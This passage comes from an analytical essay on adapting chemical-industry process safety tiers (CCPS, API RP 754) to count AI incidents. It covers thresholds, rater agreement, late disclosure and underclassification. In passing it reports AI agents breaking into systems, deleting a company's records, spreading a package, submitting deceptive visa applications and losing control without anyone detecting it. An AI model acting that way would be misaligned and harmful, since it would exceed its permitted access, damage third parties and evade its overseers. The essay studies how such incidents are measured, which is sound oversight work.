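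A threshold of ten would exclude the break-in in which Opus 4.7 deleted a company's records, which did real damage in one place. It would keep Mythos 5's package in Tier 1 because the package spread widely, although it did little and probably ran only in security vendors' closed test environments. The threshold looks like a fair compromise if judged only by the table, which omits the Opus 4.7 break-in, because the only event it removes there is the one where the model stopped itself.

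A threshold of one avoids this but includes some minor break-ins. The chemical industry has the same problem with small Tier 1 releases, and handles them through the severity score rather than the threshold.

### Would two people give the same answer?

CCPS wants indicators to be repeatable. Even with a table of quantities in kilograms, the chemical industry has needed a lot of explanation to get close to that. In CCPS's guide, 31 of the 91 pages contain worked examples and questions, arranged in sixteen tables.

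Many of the American Petroleum Institute's rulings on hard cases started as questions from companies. The institute and a refiners' trade association held quarterly webinars on the standard, and the 2016 edition added examples and definitions to settle questions raised there, according to Chemical Processing's *Process Safety* (2017). The article's author, Kelly Keim of ExxonMobil, was vice-chair of the committee that drafted the edition. The edition of August 6, 2026 again clarified definitions and added more detailed examples, among other changes, according to the institute's *API Publishes Fourth Edition of Process Safety Performance Indicators Standard* (2026).

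The best of these rulings tie a vague boundary to an act anyone can see. A leak from a truck counts as a transport accident if the truck is on the road and as a plant event if it is unloading. CCPS separates the two by the first and last steps of the loading procedure, such as placing the wheel chocks. For a ship, it uses the first line ashore and the last line removed.

An AI standard would need similar rulings, and the ten events already raise some of the questions. If a victim's scanner runs an agent's package, does the scanner count as a system the agent accessed? Is a stranger deceived by reading an agent's false message, or only by believing it? Does a limited launch begin when an outsider first gets an account or first uses one?

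Even under the industrial rules, two companies could correctly classify the same leak differently. CCPS lets a company classify a released material by laboratory analysis at the time or by the published safety data sheet. It also notes that the thresholds in kilograms and in pounds are not exactly equivalent. In both cases it tells companies to choose one method and use it consistently, which keeps each company's record comparable from year to year.

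There is very little evidence on how often raters of AI incidents agree. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to read the reports in the AI Incident Database and rate the harm in ten categories, such as physical harm and financial loss. Spot checks suggested that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20% of incidents, and by much more in a few. These checks appear to be the source of the 20% disagreement that Gomez and colleagues judged too high for deciding when to act.

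The figure is preliminary, and it compares a machine with a person, so it doesn't show how often two trained people would disagree. Mylius also found more disagreement in categories that depend on wording than in those that depend on numbers, which favors a definition with triggers that a rater can count. Commentary in the original reports led the tool to misclassify events, so Mylius had it rate severity using only structured facts about the harm. A person rating the visa applications from the task force's statement could make the same kind of mistake.

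A high percentage of agreement can also mislead when the class is small. Suppose two people rate the same 100 events, and each puts ten in Tier 1, but only six of those are the same events. They agree on those six and on the 86 that neither chose, so their agreement is 92%. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. Two raters who each picked ten events at random would agree 82% of the time, because 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. So:

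kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two raters named 14 events between them and agreed on fewer than half, so their lists would give readers quite different pictures of the industry. Almost any two people would agree on the table's harm-only column, mainly because nearly every answer in it is "No".

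Existing official wording would be hard to apply consistently. In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the definition of a control incident covers "significant" uninstructed actions that compromise "explicit or implicit" policies. Two people can read different implicit limits into the same task. In the visa case, a rater has to infer from an instruction to fill out a practice form that the real website was off limits. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies want operators to define each agent's security boundaries and scope of action, as The Vanguard USA reports. This would partly solve the problem, because a rater could use that record if the operator wrote it before the run.

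The word "uninstructed" causes a different problem. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarizes an article that the security company BeyondTrust sponsored on the news site BleepingComputer. The article argues that an agent's intent is usually unknown when an incident occurs, and that the investigator has only an identity, a set of permissions and a log of actions. BeyondTrust sells identity security, so it has a reason to prefer that evidence, but the argument still holds. A rater can apply the industrial draft's access trigger using only those records.

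People who agree on the facts can still report different totals. The same article gives one lab's record as six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, while Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. The figures are consistent if the article's six are runs, because Anthropic counted four runs against one company as a single incident.

### Late discovery and provisional ratings

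Most of the events in the table came to light weeks or months after they happened, often because somebody had started looking. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do. If so, much of the rise in reported events in 2026 came from better searching.

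Late disclosure can change a count substantially. A list of public Tier 1 events from the first half of 2026, compiled on June 30 under the industrial draft, would have had one entry, the outsiders' use of Mythos Preview. By December, the January break-in by Opus 4.6 and at least one break-in from April had also become public, so the count for the same six months had at least tripled.

A yearly report could therefore give two totals for each past year, the one first published and the current one. Readers could use the gap between them to estimate how much the latest figure will grow. The report would have to count each event in the year it happened, which is not always certain. For example, press accounts place most of the visa applications in either August 2025 or August 2026.

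When nobody can determine how long a chemical release lasted, CCPS's general instruction is to assume one hour. Its example is a tank that drains overnight through a valve somebody left open. Treating the whole spill as if it happened within one hour gives it the highest possible rating. CCPS allows a more lenient choice in its solvent-spill example. The stricter rule is the safer model for AI events, because the developer usually controls the records that would show when an intrusion began.

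Provisional ratings matter most for the industrial draft, because the extra conditions that keep its class small also make early ratings less certain. Suppose a developer finds that an intruder reached the server that holds its best model, and the logs for that week are missing. Under the harm-only draft, the rating is "No" on the first day and may stay "No" for years. Under the boundary-only draft, it is "Yes" at once because the intruder got past the access controls. The industrial draft requires a usable copy outside the developer's control, and nobody yet knows whether one exists.

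To stop such cases from staying open, each provisional entry could state the missing fact, who probably has it, and a deadline for settling it. If the deadline passed without an answer, the event would stay in Tier 1, labeled "unresolved". A developer could then clear itself by producing good records, but not by waiting.

### The industry's own thresholds have moved

A published threshold gives every company the same test, but the committee that wrote it can change it. API RP 754 has changed several times since 2010, and some of the changes lower the number of events counted without making any plant safer.

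| Edition | Change | Effect on the Tier 1 count | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Fire and explosion damage needed for Tier 1 rises from $25,000 to $100,000 | Lower | Makes such fires about as significant as other Tier 1 events |
| 2016 | Indoor thresholds fall from 50% to 10% of the outdoor ones | Higher | Computer modeling of how gas spreads showed similar consequences from smaller indoor releases |
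| 2016 | Gases such as nitrogen join the quantity table | Higher | Large releases can displace the oxygen over a wide area |
| 2021 | Outdoor releases of strong acids and bases move from Tier 1 to Tier 2 | Lower | They tended to do less harm than toxic or flammable releases |
| 2026 | Cost thresholds for Tiers 1 and 2 change | Lower than without the change | Inflation |

According to Keim's account of the 2016 change to the fire threshold, fires costing between $25,000 and $100,000 moved from Tier 1 to Tier 2. The lower limit of Tier 2 stayed at $2,500, so the combined total for the two tiers did not change. On cost alone, the invented agent break-in with $60,000 of repairs would have been Tier 1 under the 2010 threshold and Tier 2 under the 2016 one.

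The 2021 change to corrosives had no such safeguard. Strong acids and bases moved to the lowest category of Tier 2, and moderate ones dropped out of the two upper tiers, so even the combined total could fall. CCPS admits that the change may reduce the number of reported events but "does not lessen the amounts of corrosives" that escape. It adds that clearer definitions of containment, direct cost and other terms could also lower the numbers. The American Petroleum Institute's short notice, *API Recommended Practice 754, 3rd Edition*, mentions the reclassification of materials but not its effect on the count. A reader who saw only the yearly totals could mistake a change of definition for an improvement.

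The inflation adjustment is easier to defend. If prices rise 3% a year for ten years, damage that once cost $100,000 costs about $134,000. With a fixed threshold, fires of the same size would gradually move from Tier 2 to Tier 1, and the industry's safety record would appear to worsen. The institute's announcement does not give the new dollar amounts. Keim does not claim that inflation explains the 2016 change, and it cannot, since prices came nowhere near quadrupling between 2010 and 2016.

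All of these reasons are plausible, and some of the changes raised the count. The industry also tightened its reporting by making severity scores compulsory in the 2021 edition, after the committee had voted down a proposal to do so in 2016. The more serious concern is who made the decisions. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) notes that the drafting committee included no regulators, community leaders or environmental groups, though the board had wanted them to take part. It also notes that the institute had invited broad participation and that its process met the national rules for openness and balance.

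AI thresholds would probably change faster than chemical ones, because AI models change faster than chemicals. The simplest way to keep events comparable is to publish each event's tier along with facts such as the number of systems, the repair cost and the model version. Anyone could then apply an old threshold to new events or a new threshold to old ones. Hoefer makes the related argument that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record.

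### Reasons to rate an event lower

CCPS also wants indicators to be independent of outside pressure, which an AI developer would feel strongly. Anthropic filed for a public share offering in October 2026, and a company about to sell shares has an obvious interest in keeping its list of serious events short. A company may not act on that interest, however, as Anthropic itself had reported the visa applications to the government.

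Each draft gives a developer a different way to lower its count. Under the harm-only draft, it could label repair work as investigation or deny that its model contributed to an injury. Under the boundary-only draft, it could set limits so loose that an agent's behavior never fell outside them. Under the industrial draft, the easiest method is to raise a capability threshold. If a developer raised its threshold for cyber ability above that of its best model, the outsiders' use of Mythos Preview and the hypothetical theft would drop out of the table, and the industrial total would fall from six to four. The break-ins and the espionage campaign would stay, because their triggers do not depend on how the developer classifies its model. This is a reason to have several triggers and to let outsiders set the thresholds.

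The White House task force's warning against late reports should make developers disclose events sooner, but a company that fears penalties may report on time and describe the event as minor. The government could rate events itself. According to Hoefer, the task force has put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents to federal officials. But officials have their own reasons to skew a rating, and the task force's description of the visa forms as fraud suggests that they may rate events too severely.

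Underclassification is hard to prove from totals, even in industries with decades of figures. Ashraf and Gwilt (2026), in *Multi-company analysis reveals concentrated risk patterns with serious injuries and fatalities*, report that in oil and gas drilling the rate of recordable injuries fell by 89% between 2001 and 2025, while the death rate fell by 74%. Drillers therefore recorded more than twice as many deaths per recorded injury in 2025 as in 2001. Injuries left out of the records could produce this pattern, but Ashraf and Gwilt argue instead that minor injuries and deaths have different causes, so preventing minor injuries does not prevent deaths to the same degree.

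Their method suggests one way to check a rating. They classified 331 recorded injuries from five drilling companies by what could reasonably have happened if each were repeated or if small details had differed, instead of by what did happen. An auditor could do the same with a sample of a developer's lower-tier events and ask whether any belonged in a higher tier. Two auditors might judge the same event differently, but neither would have the developer's financial stake in the rating.

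Another check is to look for events that cluster just below a threshold. If refineries reported many fires that cost $95,000 and hardly any that cost $105,000, an auditor would have reason to examine the estimates. This works only with many events. With about eight Tier 1 events a year across the AI industry, an auditor would have to read the Tier 2 files one at a time.
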